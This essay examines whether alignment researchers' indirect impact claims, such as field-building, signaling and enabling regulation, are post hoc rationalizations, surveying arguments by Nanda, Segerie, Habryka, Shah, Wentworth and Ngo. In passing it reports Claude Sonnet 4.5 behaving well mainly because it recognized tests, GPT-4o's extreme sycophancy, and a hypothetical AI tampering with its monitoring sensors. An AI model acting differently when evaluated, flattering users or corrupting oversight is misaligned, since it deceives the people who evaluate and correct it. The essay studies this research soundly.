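# Indirect impact claims in alignment research and the charge of post hoc rationalization

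## What indirect impact claims are and when they count as rationalization

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. They usually defend a project by its technical result, such as a method for catching a model that lies. They also defend projects by their indirect impact, saying that the work draws able people into the field, shows outsiders how serious the problem is, or gives governments something to build rules on. Critics answer that researchers often choose work because it is interesting, easy to fund or good for a career, and think of these benefits afterwards. The critics call this post hoc rationalization, because the researchers present a justification they found later as their original reason.

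### Theories of impact

A theory of impact, which many writers call a theory of change, is the stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a better outcome. The idea is also used outside AI. *Unlocking Research Potential*, from Stanford Impact Labs, recommends it to scholars who hope their work will do some social good. *Creating a Theory of Change*, from Effective Thesis, describes it as a step-by-step plan for having an impact with a research project and advises writing it at the start.

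*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, gives a compact example. The team wants developers to be able to measure how well aligned future models are. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, so a useful intermediate goal is to stop models from acting differently when tested. Researchers can't study future models yet, so they try to suppress this behavior in a current model that shows it.

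The team had in mind Anthropic's alignment tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior in these tests dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

Alignment researchers have a particular reason to be able to give such a chain. A mathematician can justify a theorem by showing that it is new and correct, but alignment research exists to prevent a kind of harm, and researchers can't test their methods on the systems that most worry them because those systems don't exist yet. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety therefore included a "theory of change" for nearly every research agenda it covered (an agenda is a line of research pursued over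 years under one guiding idea). The expectation applies even to the most abstract work. According to *How theory can help AI safety*, it is very hard to see how papers in category theory, a branch of pure mathematics, could change what programmers at OpenAI type, but people who do such work still need to explain their reasons "for the sake of coordination".

Most of the disputed cases come from two research agendas. One is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal computations. A trained network is an enormous collection of numbers that no programmer wrote. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's most ambitious goal as specifying the whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, a founding figure of the field who works at Google DeepMind, Wiblin says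 the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. He also reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious goal is probably dead.

The other agenda is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Usually, people compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the original model is trained to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. RLHF's status as safety research is open to dispute because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can make a model more capable in general.

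### Direct and indirect routes

A theory of impact is direct if the technical result itself makes AI systems safer. An indirect impact claim is that research helps by influencing people or institutions. One project can have both kinds of justification. For example, a team might build a lie detector for language models that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements the model internally represents as false.

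On the direct route, developers run the detector on a model before releasing it. If the model deceives them, the detector flags it, and they fix the model or withhold it.

The team could also describe the project as field-building. The problem is well defined, a student can make progress on it in a summer without much computing power, and some of the students drawn in by the puzzle go on to work on harder safety problems.

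Or the team could appeal to signaling, arguing that a careful paper at a leading conference shows other machine learning researchers that deception by AI systems is a respectable subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", so it is easy to see why such a signal seemed valuable. Transformer also reports that safety research is gaining ground in ordinary computer science departments, so the signal is presumably worth less now.

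The policy version of an indirect impact claim is that legislators can more easily require an audit when an auditing tool exists. Demonstrating even a crude detector to a committee might persuade its members that models can deceive.

Only the direct impact claim depends on the detector working well. A mediocre detector can still attract students, lend respectability and impress a committee, though a law that relied on it could do real damage by certifying dangerous models as honest. This makes it easy to fall back on indirect claims after a disappointing result, which is a large part of why critics distrust indirect claims.

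Researchers have published lists that mix the two kinds. Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, collected 19 arguments he had heard for why the field matters. Some are direct, such as checking a trained model for misalignment and deploying it only if it passes. Others depend on how institutions and people respond. Companies might come to treat interpreting a system as part of due diligence, regulators might write better rules if they had tools for auditing, and a clear example of a deceptive model might help people coordinate a slowdown. He also asked a small discussion group to rate the arguments out of ten. The group rated speeding up other alignment research highest and auditing for deception second, and rated enabling regulation and enabling cooperation between rival developers lowest. Nanda warned readers not to take these ratings seriously, but they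 give some reason to doubt that enthusiasts for interpretability rest their case mainly on its indirect effects.

An indirect effect can also be the opposite of the one intended. *Impact stories for model internals*, a list that grew out of a 2023 workshop for AI researchers, has an entry on communicating AI risk. According to the entry, contrasting an old model that researchers understand fairly well with a new one that they don't could show people how little anyone knows. The entry also includes the opposite possibility, that progress in interpretability creates a false sense of security.

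Even so, indirect claims are not inferior to direct ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "simplistic" to demand that all safety work reduce risk directly. They draw on hazard analysis, the study of how accidents happen in industries such as aviation and chemicals, where investigators have largely stopped looking for a single root cause. Accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, including an organization's attitude to safety, the size of its safety team, competitive pressure and regulation. Research that improves one of these can reduce risk without fixing a particular fault. Their category of "diffuse" effects is wider than indirect impact as defined above, since it also includes technical matters such as backup components and cheaper safety features, but their argument applies to field-building and policy as well.

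### What makes a justification a rationalization

In *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed that a person rationalizes when they believe a claim, explicitly try to justify it, and in doing so come to accept some justification as the rational grounds for the belief, while the real causes of the belief are very different from those grounds. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2017), Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Jonathan Ellis put more weight on the mechanism, in which a factor with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, leads someone to favor a conclusion and then biases how they search for and assess justifications. This kind of reasoning is also called motivated reasoning.

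In a dispute about research, the belief is that a project is worth doing. The charge is that something other than the stated benefit caused the choice, that the justification came later, and that the researcher presents it as the reason for the choice. Suppose the lie-detector team took up its project because the members already had the code and liked the puzzle, and the detector does little better than chance. Eighteen months in, after spending money and effort it cannot recover (a sunk cost), the team writes in a grant report that the purpose had always been to train new researchers. If the members have come to believe this, they have rationalized.

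The charge of rationalization would fail if the team's original proposal had sincerely named training as the purpose, because the team would then have had an indirect aim from the start. Plenty of real work has an indirect aim. Arb Research, for example, describes evaluations of what AI models can do as a way to keep both the leading developers and regulators informed, which is an openly political use for a technical product. Such an aim may be unwise or come to nothing, but failing to achieve it is not rationalization.

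Or the team might say openly in its report that it chose the project for fun and only later noticed that students were learning a lot from it. Google DeepMind recommends something similar on a small scale. Its researchers may follow their curiosity for a fixed period, but must then find a concrete task that tests whatever they think they have discovered. The team there says openly that they may choose this task afterwards to fit the discovery.

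Lying is also different from rationalization. If the members know that training was never the purpose and write the sentence to please a funder, they have not accepted the justification themselves, so the case does not meet Schwitzgebel's conditions. The funder reads the same sentence in either case, which is one reason why the charge of rationalization is hard to prove from documents alone, and why a critic who makes it should be slow to imply dishonesty.

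The remaining case is honest revision, in which researchers openly change their theory of impact in response to evidence and concede what the old theory got wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team may be an example. It announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks, said it was disappointed by the progress of that work, and admitted "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 research on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into parts that people can interpret. Outsiders may still doubt that a revision is as honest as it looks, but a team that names its own mistakes is at least not pretending that it had the new reason from the start.

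People often find reasons for a research direction after they already believe in it, and that timing alone proves little about whether they are rationalizing. In the comments on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, the reader who selected the list for wider attention said they had long had a vague sense that interpretability should help somehow, but had "a surprisingly hard time" spelling out how. Someone in that position believes first, finds the reasons afterwards, and is open about the order. Third parties can also identify a paper's benefits. Hendrycks and Mazeika devised a questionnaire on how a paper reduces catastrophic risk, and illustrated it by filling it in for other researchers' well-known paper on training image classifiers to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. They listed "field-building through creating a metric" among its benefits. That may well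 be correct, but it isn't evidence of why the original researchers took up the subject.

### A rationalized claim may still be true

The team with the bad detector rationalized in its flattering grant report, but its claim about field-building would still be true if nine students did enter the field through the project and six of them would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Conversely, a team can sincerely announce on the first day that its project will bring people into the field, and then attract nobody.

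Whether a claim is rationalized and whether it is true are therefore separate questions that need different evidence. An investigator would want the team's early emails, proposals and rejected drafts to answer the first, and would need to find the students and ask what they would have done instead to answer the second.

Ellis (2016), in a blog post written with Schwitzgebel, considers a strong version of this point in philosophy, that nobody need care why a philosopher holds a view because only the quality of the arguments matters. On this view, it is no objection to a proposed structure of benzene that it came to a chemist in a dream, provided the chemist can defend it to colleagues afterwards. The post grants that this reply has some merit but argues that rationalization does far more harm than good. The first harm it lists is overconfidence, since people who look only for support tend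 to end up surer than their evidence allows. For indirect impact claims, how much the team's motives matter depends on what other evidence is available. Someone with good records of where the students went can ignore those motives, but a funder who has only the team's word, as is often the case, has reason to discount it.

People disagree about how often the charge is justified and what to do about it. Some critics hold that most indirect impact claims are rationalizations. They can cite doubts about the claimed benefits, such as those in Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), which began as a critique of Nanda's list, but such doubts don't prove what motivated the claims. Defenders reply that discovering uses late is normal in science, and one commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* invites readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to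 predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Others blame the rewards that funders and employers offer for a good story about impact, and conclude that the procedures for stating and checking such stories have to change.

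## The case that indirect benefits are attached afterwards

Critics of indirect impact claims seldom have the early emails or rejected drafts that could prove a rationalization. They argue from what outsiders can see, such as how many different reasons researchers give for the same work and which projects newcomers choose. Several also make claims about what researchers were really thinking, for which they have much less evidence.

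### Nineteen reasons for one kind of work

Nanda already worked on interpretability at Anthropic when he wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* in 2022. He wanted to think more clearly about how research like his reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something about as bad). The list took him one to three hours. Several of the arguments came from a summary by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, of the views of Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability team. Nanda admitted that he had not thought hard about the categories and that some overlapped.

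A critic can fairly point out that Nanda had the job before he wrote down the reasons. But other people were already making these arguments, and he did not claim that all 19 had led him into the field. His list is good evidence that there were many reasons for interpretability in 2022, but poor evidence about why anyone chose to work on it.

Besides the entries on company norms and regulation, two entries predict a "cultural shift" in machine learning. In one, researchers who understand their models better also get better at avoiding failures. In the other, they notice how little they understand now. Olah's analogy is a person who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood and sees no reason to worry about a bigger bridge. After watching someone carefully analyze a bridge's structure, that person will notice when nobody does it. The argument about coordinating a slowdown is a sub-point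 of a more technical entry on looking for real examples of the failures that theorists predict.

One entry, labelled "epistemic learned helplessness", names no specific benefit. In it, Nanda asks "do we even need a theory of impact?" and wonders in what world it would not help to understand how black-box systems work.

His discussion group ranked the entry on real examples of failure, which includes the slowdown argument, fourth of 19. Most of the other institutional entries ranked lower, with company norms 12th, the two cultural shifts 14th and 16th, and regulation 18th. On these admittedly hasty ratings, the group found the claim that interpretability needs no theory of impact, which ranked 15th, more convincing than the claim that it would help regulators.

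Reviewing the post later, Nanda said he went back and forth on whether to think about theories of impact from day to day or just do good science. Either way, he preferred to keep several theories in mind rather than reason backwards from one fragile one. This makes sense as a hedge. If 19 arguments were independent and each had a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 62%. But most of Nanda's arguments require researchers to read reliable facts out of a model's internals, so they would tend to fail together. A long list also makes it easy to drop an argument without changing the work. A researcher who gives up on auditing as a justification can switch to norms, then to culture, and keep running the same experiments.

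### What remains when the direct reasons fail

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught at AI safety bootcamps, recalls that after he gave a talk on AI risks, followed by a presentation on interpretability, someone asked him what the point of interpretability was. He found the question awkward, and he answers it at length in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

Segerie thinks researchers expect interpretability to serve too many aims at once. He borrows the advice that donors who want both to feel generous and to do the most good should pay for the two separately, because one donation rarely does both well. By the same reasoning, someone who wants better regulation should work on regulation, and someone who wants recruits should design something for recruiting.

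Segerie also thinks people can pursue nearly every aim on the list better without interpretability. Nanda's example of predicting future systems was the discovery of induction heads, small mechanisms that help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen. They appear suddenly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities the same way. Segerie replies that nobody needed to look inside the model to learn this. Researchers could see the sudden gain by regularly asking the model to copy a random sequence, and interpretability only told them which mechanism appeared at the same time.

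Segerie predicted that if DeepMind ever announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would probably have done so mainly through ordinary prompting. He cited Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels offer some means of combating deception, and judged that the field had reached level two.

He made that prediction in 2023, and it now looks too strong. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, work on the model's internals revealed misaligned behavior that ordinary testing had missed. One such case doesn't refute his general point. Anyone who defends a method by its benefits has to compare it with the alternatives, and Nanda doesn't do this in his list. Segerie adds that the list also leaves out possible harms, such as a false sense of control or insights that help developers build more capable models. Nanda only set out to collect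 arguments in favor, but a funder who treats such a list as a full assessment will be too optimistic.

After working through the other theories, Segerie names outreach as his best remaining case for interpretability, though he puts a question mark in the heading. He calls the field a "honeypot" for junior researchers because it is engaging and very good at attracting technical people. He uses it in his own classes, but he already has enough material for ten hours of teaching. He also thinks most of the people it attracts would then do better to work on something else.

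This objection to the outreach argument is more serious than it may seem, because someone can accept that interpretability attracts people and still deny that this justifies the *next* interpretability project. A team that defends new work by its power to recruit would have to show that it would recruit better than the existing papers and demonstrations already do.

Segerie, a critic, arrived at recruitment by rejecting the direct reasons one by one, so the essay is not a record of researchers doing the same. Nanda's list does not include attracting students through the charm of the work. The nearest entry is that real examples of misalignment might convince skeptics and bring more people to the problem, which requires a technical finding.

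Segerie's figures on junior researchers are his firmest evidence:

- At the end of ARENA, a training program in AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects in June 2023 were on interpretability.
- Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research drew 3.12 times as many participants as its hackathons on other subjects.
- At the last three ML4Good bootcamps, all the students started out interested in interpretability.
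- The interpretability streams of SERI MATS, a mentoring program, were among the hardest to get into, and he says that rejected applicants lost motivation.

These figures show that newcomers in 2023 concentrated on one subject, but not why. Interpretability may have been fun, easy to try on a laptop, or what the course had just taught. Some students may have read the arguments and believed them. Segerie says that he drifted into the field while looking for a use for his mathematical background, and he suspects others did the same. He also says that researchers chose to study induction heads because they were easy to study, but offers no source. He warned readers at the start that he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong.

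### Making the field look legitimate

Segerie quotes Oliver Habryka, who ran Lightcone, making a harsher claim about alignment research as a whole. Lightcone opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and in the communities around it. About 500 to 600 people used the office before Lightcone decided to close it in March 2023. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), the team published internal messages about the decision.

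In one of them, first written in October 2022, Habryka said that a "really substantial fraction" of the people doing alignment research were mainly trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit". He thought many good people could tell, and felt deceived. He also thought it spoiled the field's judgment, because people argued about the secondary effects of research when they should have asked whether the work had produced anything true and useful for aligning AI.

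Habryka complains about people who want the indirect benefit from the start but present their work as an attempt to solve the technical problem. Like the charge of post hoc rationalization, his complaint is about a gap between the stated reason and the real one, but in his version the direct route is the cover story. If he is right, the remedy is for researchers to admit their indirect aims more readily, and a funder who rewards only direct aims will make the problem worse.

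Readers disputed how much of the field he had described. One guessed 10 to 20%. Habryka answered that around 70% of the field, measured by funding and full-time staff, was work aimed at legitimacy. He included basically all of DeepMind's safety work in that group, though he called the people there well-intentioned.

Rohin Shah, who worked on safety at DeepMind, agreed in reply that a fair amount of DeepMind's safety work, and of his own especially, was meant to give the field credibility, and he defended this as a good thing to do. But he estimated that such work made up about 10% of the current effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams. The share had been nearer 20% during a project on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong elsewhere. DeepMind's researchers had been collecting examples of this, which Shah counted as work for credibility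 because people in the field had mostly worked out the idea by then.

Habryka was surprised, because he had based his view largely on conversations with Shah. He remembered Shah saying that basically all his work, and that of most people he worked with at DeepMind, was about convincing others that the problem was real. Habryka added that he meant people's motives, not how they divided their time. Shah thought he might have said something like this about himself and his collaborators while they were working on goal misgeneralization. He doubted that anyone could define a measure of motives, but guessed that the share was between 10% and 50%. Habryka accepted that he had probably mistaken a remark about a few collaborators for one about the whole team.

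So his estimate for one of the best-known safety teams depended heavily on an ambiguous remark. The exchange shows that a senior DeepMind researcher considered legitimacy a real aim of some of DeepMind's research and was willing to say so in public, but not that it was the main aim of most people there.

Shah suspected that the real disagreement was about whether DeepMind's experiments were useful. This seems right, and claims about motive often have this problem. Someone who thinks an experiment is worthless will wonder why intelligent people run it, and a wish to look respectable is an obvious answer. No such explanation is needed if the experiment seems useful. Another reader pointed out that the percentages also depend on who counts as part of the field. Habryka was apparently including many grant recipients who had gone on to do PhDs and had not yet produced alignment research.

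Those grant recipients count against the idea that indirect benefits are usually afterthoughts. Habryka, who helped award grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, said it had funded more independent researchers whose *primary plan* was close to making the field seem legitimate than researchers with a plan to solve the problem. If the applicants told the fund this, they stated the indirect aim before they did the work. Shah had stated his own indirect aims publicly about three years before this exchange, so he did not invent them to rescue a disappointing project. He wrote that he valued alignment research partly for training people, for building the credibility that would lead developers to use its solutions, and for influencing which systems they deploy.

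A further comment distinguished two meanings of "seem legit." Researchers may want to explain to their colleagues in machine learning why alignment matters, or they may want the field to have high status so that they can feel secure and important in it. Habryka had meant to include explaining, which he called reasonable for some people to do. But he worried that it slides easily into pursuing status, and that bad things happen when most of a field is doing it. His evidence for the slide was his own impressions of the field, and he acknowledged their limits. He said he felt alienated as the people around him became more professional, and that people who feel that way often invent "fancy rationalizations" for preferring how things used to be.

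### Easy problems first, reasons second

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has an explanation for the crowding that Segerie counted. His 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, retells the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers do the same, working on problems they can make progress on and neglecting the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

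Much of his explanation involves no self-deception. He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on alignment. Alice tries to find out how to elicit a model's knowledge even when people can't check its answers. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and leaves for governance work. Bob studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other and a human judges. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and continues to receive funding. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left in it will be working on easy problems, even if everyone has been honest.

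This selection effect fits Segerie's figures well. A student who must finish a project by the end of a course has good reason to choose one with a quick result. The effect would also leave a field full of people who sincerely believe in their work, because those who lost faith in theirs have left. An outsider might then mistake the field's agreement for evidence. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems could still be the right ones under this model, but their popularity is poor evidence that they are.

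Wentworth adds a third character, Carol, to explain why newcomers also *start* with easy problems. While working on Alice's problem, she notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. In extreme cases, nobody could detect that anything was wrong, and the feedback used to correct the system would be worthless. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. Wentworth says that she rationalizes this flinch only afterwards. She may say that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that an easier version will still be useful progress, or that her work is only for near-term AI systems, which will then help to solve the rest. He thinks that most often she doesn't even consider whether her work is useful, because her friends behave as if it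 is.

Carol's excuses are all claims about technical progress, not about recruiting students or persuading regulators. If Wentworth is right, then, a researcher can rationalize a direct route as easily as an indirect one, and a funder who distrusts only the indirect claims will miss much of the problem. In the case he calls most common, Carol never tries to justify her choice, so it isn't even a rationalization in Schwitzgebel's sense.

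Wentworth says he mostly takes it as given that researchers neglect the hard problems, and he links to other essays for the underlying argument. He acknowledges that most researchers would disagree, and that he is speculating about what goes on in their heads and being unfair to them. His evidence for the flinch is his experience of talking to researchers and one secondhand report from a workshop. People there tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt, and apparently they too tended to adopt a convenient assumption and declare the puzzle impossible without it.

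A deeper weakness in the story of Carol is that it offers no way to tell a rationalization from a good reason. Wentworth says that someone who flinches can always find a rationalization, and will promptly find another if argued out of the first. But a researcher with a good reason to start on a simpler version of a problem, which is how people solve many hard problems, would say the same things as Carol, and couldn't clear themselves if every answer counted as a sign of the flinch. The selection model is stronger because it can be tested. Someone could follow a group of new researchers for a few years and record who left, why, and what they had been working on, but Wentworth reports no such data.

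### A scenario for every project

Wentworth doesn't explain why his researchers can always find a reason. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, offers an explanation in *What just happened?* (August 2026). He thinks the trouble began when alignment researchers started to justify their work by its effects "on the margin", meaning the difference that one more project makes, given what everyone else will do. To estimate that difference, a researcher has to compare the future with the project to the future without it. The future could go many ways, and the past could also have gone many ways if the researcher had not intervened. Anyone who strongly wants to have an impact, or has a good salary to protect, can focus on the possibilities that suit them.

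Suppose the team with the lie detector is unsure about four things: whether very powerful AI will arrive soon, whether current methods will work on it, whether governments will require audits, and whether another team would build the detector anyway. With two possible answers to each question, there are 16 scenarios. An honest estimate would multiply the good or harm the project does in each scenario by the probability of that scenario, then add up the results. But a team that wants to continue can make its case by vividly describing one scenario in which the detector matters, without saying how likely it is.

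This is the strongest part of the critics' case because it holds even if everyone is sincere. A justification is evidence for a project only if it would be harder to find for a useless project. Suppose that clever researchers can produce a plausible story for 99% of useful projects and 95% of useless ones. Hearing such a story should raise a funder's estimate that a project is useful from 30% to only about 31%. Whether or not the researchers are rationalizing, the story is weak evidence because it was so easy to find, and the funder should ask for evidence that would be hard to produce for a bad project. Indirect claims are especially exposed to this argument because they depend on the choices of students, officials and rival companies, which are further open questions.

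Most of Ngo's own examples concern research that made AI more capable while the researchers called it alignment. One is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who was working on it, arguing roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This argument drew in several researchers who cared about alignment, and WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo makes similar complaints about RLHF, and about the claim that faster progress now would prevent a more dangerous jump later. He compares all such reasoning to that of an investor who says the market is a bubble but promises to put your money in while prices rise and take it out before they fall. The plan could work, but it depends on predicting what everyone else will do, and people fool themselves about that very easily.

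In one case, Ngo tries to infer insincerity from what people did. Some researchers at DeepMind argued that speeding up language models would be good for safety, because language models were a safer path to advanced AI than systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Ngo observes that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all went on to enlarge language models and then add reinforcement learning to them. He reasons that people who were really afraid of reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to do that.

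This is better evidence than a guess about someone's feelings, because it compares a stated belief with a later choice that the belief should have affected. But it is far from conclusive. Ngo doesn't show that the people who made the argument also added the reinforcement learning, and someone could fear systems that learn everything from rewards while accepting a modest amount of reinforcement learning on top of a language model. He allows that the original argument may have been good reasoning at the time, though he thinks rationalization is much more likely.

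Ngo also applies his doubts about marginal reasoning to his own side. He says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because to work that out he would have to reason about consequences on a large scale, which he can't do reliably. He is less cautious about motives. He concedes that it's hard to know what led any given person to accept an argument, and that he can't tell which of an early Anthropic paper's authors were sincere, but he has deliberately stopped treating people's own accounts of their motives as authoritative. He therefore relies on his own reading of people, which he has already had to correct once. He originally cited Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before leading Anthropic, as unwilling to hold back even a paper that would obviously speed up AI, but retracted the claim after seeing further evidence.

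## The case that research often shows its uses late

Three years before Ngo accused alignment researchers of choosing whichever future suited them, he defended interpretability against Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. In the highest-scoring comment under the essay, Ngo strongly disagreed because he thought Segerie was using the wrong kind of reasoning for new science. He argued that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits.

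Ngo distinguished researchers who "backchain", working backwards from the outcome they want to something they can do today, from those who "forward-chain". Forward-chaining researchers start with what they can investigate now, go where experiments give useful feedback, and look for uses as their understanding grows. Ngo thought that alignment researchers backchain too much and that most machine learning researchers do it too little. He called interpretability clearly the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and said this alone was enough to recommend it, though he conceded that too many junior researchers were probably going into it.

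Segerie replied that any research agenda can appeal to uses nobody can imagine yet, so the appeal can't help anyone choose between agendas. He saw no alternative to examining each agenda and listing its main difficulties. Ngo answered that much of the essay took the form "I don't see how this would help", and that of course nobody sees how until someone invents the technique.

Both have a point, because they are talking about different decisions. The lack of a known route is weak evidence against a young field, but a funder who can support only one of two young fields still has to compare them. Ngo made such a comparison himself when he called interpretability the best bet. Another reader challenged it, and the two argued about the content of the research, as Segerie had wanted. The reader said that if the goal is a principled understanding of deep learning, researchers should work directly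 on mathematical theories of it and use interpretability to find where those theories fail. Ngo doubted that the existing theories could do much to connect neural networks to the real world.

### Distrusting predictions in both directions

In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo attacks researchers for justifying their work by its consequences, and objects to accepting research because somebody has predicted its benefits. This is consistent with his 2023 objection to rejecting research because nobody could predict its benefits. In both cases he doubts that people can predict the effects of research well enough to base the decision on them.

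He therefore proposes a different standard, under which research is robustly valuable if people of high integrity do it in pursuit of deep scientific understanding. He also advises researchers to choose subjects as if for many others, since others may copy them. This favors subjects that reward deep investigation over those that merely look helpful on the margin. In the comments below the post, he praises work on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. He often pictures Darwin staring in fascination at birds and beetles that others found mundane.

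Ngo still relies on prediction to some extent. In 2023 he wrote that "the way you get safety by design" is to understand what is going on inside neural networks. That is also a theory of impact, with one very long step from understanding to safety, and it predicts that understanding will make AI systems safer and not just more capable. A theory this coarse has the advantage of giving researchers fewer details to adjust to reach the conclusion they want. But it offers little help in deciding which kind of understanding to seek, and outsiders will find it hard to judge which researchers have integrity.

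### Building tools before choosing their uses

Segerie asked DeepMind for a written plan of what it expected its interpretability research to achieve. Shah, speaking only for himself, replied that he saw the work mainly as a bet on new "affordances", meaning things researchers become able to do and can then use to build alignment techniques.

Shah gave some examples. In a debate between AI systems, a tool that shows what topics a model is thinking about would let each debater criticize the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. He admitted that it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. Another tool might identify the consideration that decides a model's answer, which would help testers design situations that mislead the model. After a near-disaster, investigators could use the same tool to work out whether the model was deceiving people, exploiting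 a badly specified goal, or missing a fact.

Shah said he doesn't usually try too hard to work backward from such uses to today's projects, because he thinks it is very difficult to predict what several more years of work will make possible. He still had clear preferences between projects. He was losing interest in tracing by hand how a model carries out a simple algorithmic task, because these projects kept reusing well-tested techniques. He wanted more attempts to fix faults in real models. He didn't necessarily expect interpretability to beat other methods at this yet, but he said a practical task "keeps you honest", since a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at it. He added that some people disagree because they think practical tasks draw effort away from the field's fundamental problems.

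Shah's version of the defense is more useful to a research manager than Ngo's, because a manager can ask each year whether the team can now do something it couldn't do before, without forecasting the final use. Shah also had a different reason for the work. He liked principled understanding, but said he wouldn't do basic research on interpretability if that were his goal. So two prominent defenders recommended the same research for reasons that only partly overlap, and the same pattern made critics suspicious of Nanda's longlist.

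### Famous successes and forgotten failures

The argument for research without a planned use is older than AI safety. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study, argued that the real credit for radio belonged to James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had studied electromagnetic waves without caring about any use. Guglielmo Marconi, in his view, only supplied the last practical step. Flexner wanted institutions to let scholars follow their curiosity, and accepted that this would waste some money. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the Second World War, made a similar case to the government in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945). He argued that basic research builds up a stock of knowledge that later applications draw on, and that public money should support it.

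Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, applies this kind of argument to AI. He has seen neural networks go from a mocked dead end to the basis of the whole field, and reinforcement learning go from deeply unfashionable to the most popular subject, seemingly overnight, in 2022. These changes have made him reluctant to dismiss anything out of hand. To encourage interpretability researchers who are tired of skeptics, he lists four fields that people once considered obscure and irrelevant: theoretical physics, number theory, information theory and neural networks.

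All four examples are successes, so generalizing from them is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group by the members that did well enough to be remembered. Suppose that 200 lines of research looked useless in some decade and four of them later transformed an industry. The success rate was 2%. If only ten lines had looked useless and four had succeeded, the rate would have been 40%, but the list of famous cases would be the same. A list of successes therefore gives almost no information about the odds for a field that looks useless today.

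Flexner's argument survives this objection, because research with a 2% success rate can be well worth funding if it is cheap and the successes are enormous. But the argument supports funding many such projects. A researcher who wants to use it to justify one project needs some reason to think that project is at least as promising as the others.

Alignment researchers also have less time than most scientists. About thirty years passed between Maxwell's theory and Marconi's radio, and about two centuries passed before some of the number theory behind modern encryption was put to use. A technique for catching deceptive models will help little if researchers find a use for it decades after the first dangerous models appear. Ngo advises alignment researchers to panic less about short timelines, and his preference for deep investigation makes much more sense for researchers who can follow that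 advice.

An unexpected use also doesn't have to be a good one. Potts says theoretical physics became relevant with the atomic bomb. He also reports that the discovery of induction heads, the pattern-copying mechanisms whose value Segerie had questioned, led to better state space models, an alternative design for language models. The discovery therefore had a practical use, but making models work better does not necessarily make them safer.

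Potts says he still has no success story for interpretability in safety. He points to the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a finding about the model's internal mechanisms. Potts wrote this in August 2025, shortly before Anthropic's work on the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided something close to such a story. Barez, Haklay and colleagues also describe growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical impact, and they propose judging it by whether its insights support concrete decisions outside the field.

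The historical examples are an even weaker defense of indirect impact claims. Maxwell's work led to radio because his equations were right, not because it had drawn students into physics or influenced Parliament. Such cases support a team doing good technical work with no known direct route to safety, but not one whose technical work has failed and which now points to its effect on regulators. A team can't claim both that nobody could have foreseen the use of its work and that it began the work for that use.

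### A critic changes his mind

Segerie reviewed his own essay more than a year after publishing it, which gives a small test of how well early judgments of a technique hold up. He had known about the idea behind sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into interpretable parts, but some friends had tried it and it hadn't seemed to work. He was then "genuinely surprised" by how well it did work, and concluded that he had been too confident. He had also become more sympathetic to exploratory projects that might offer abilities not yet known, and he said he should have been more charitable about the value of understanding models better.

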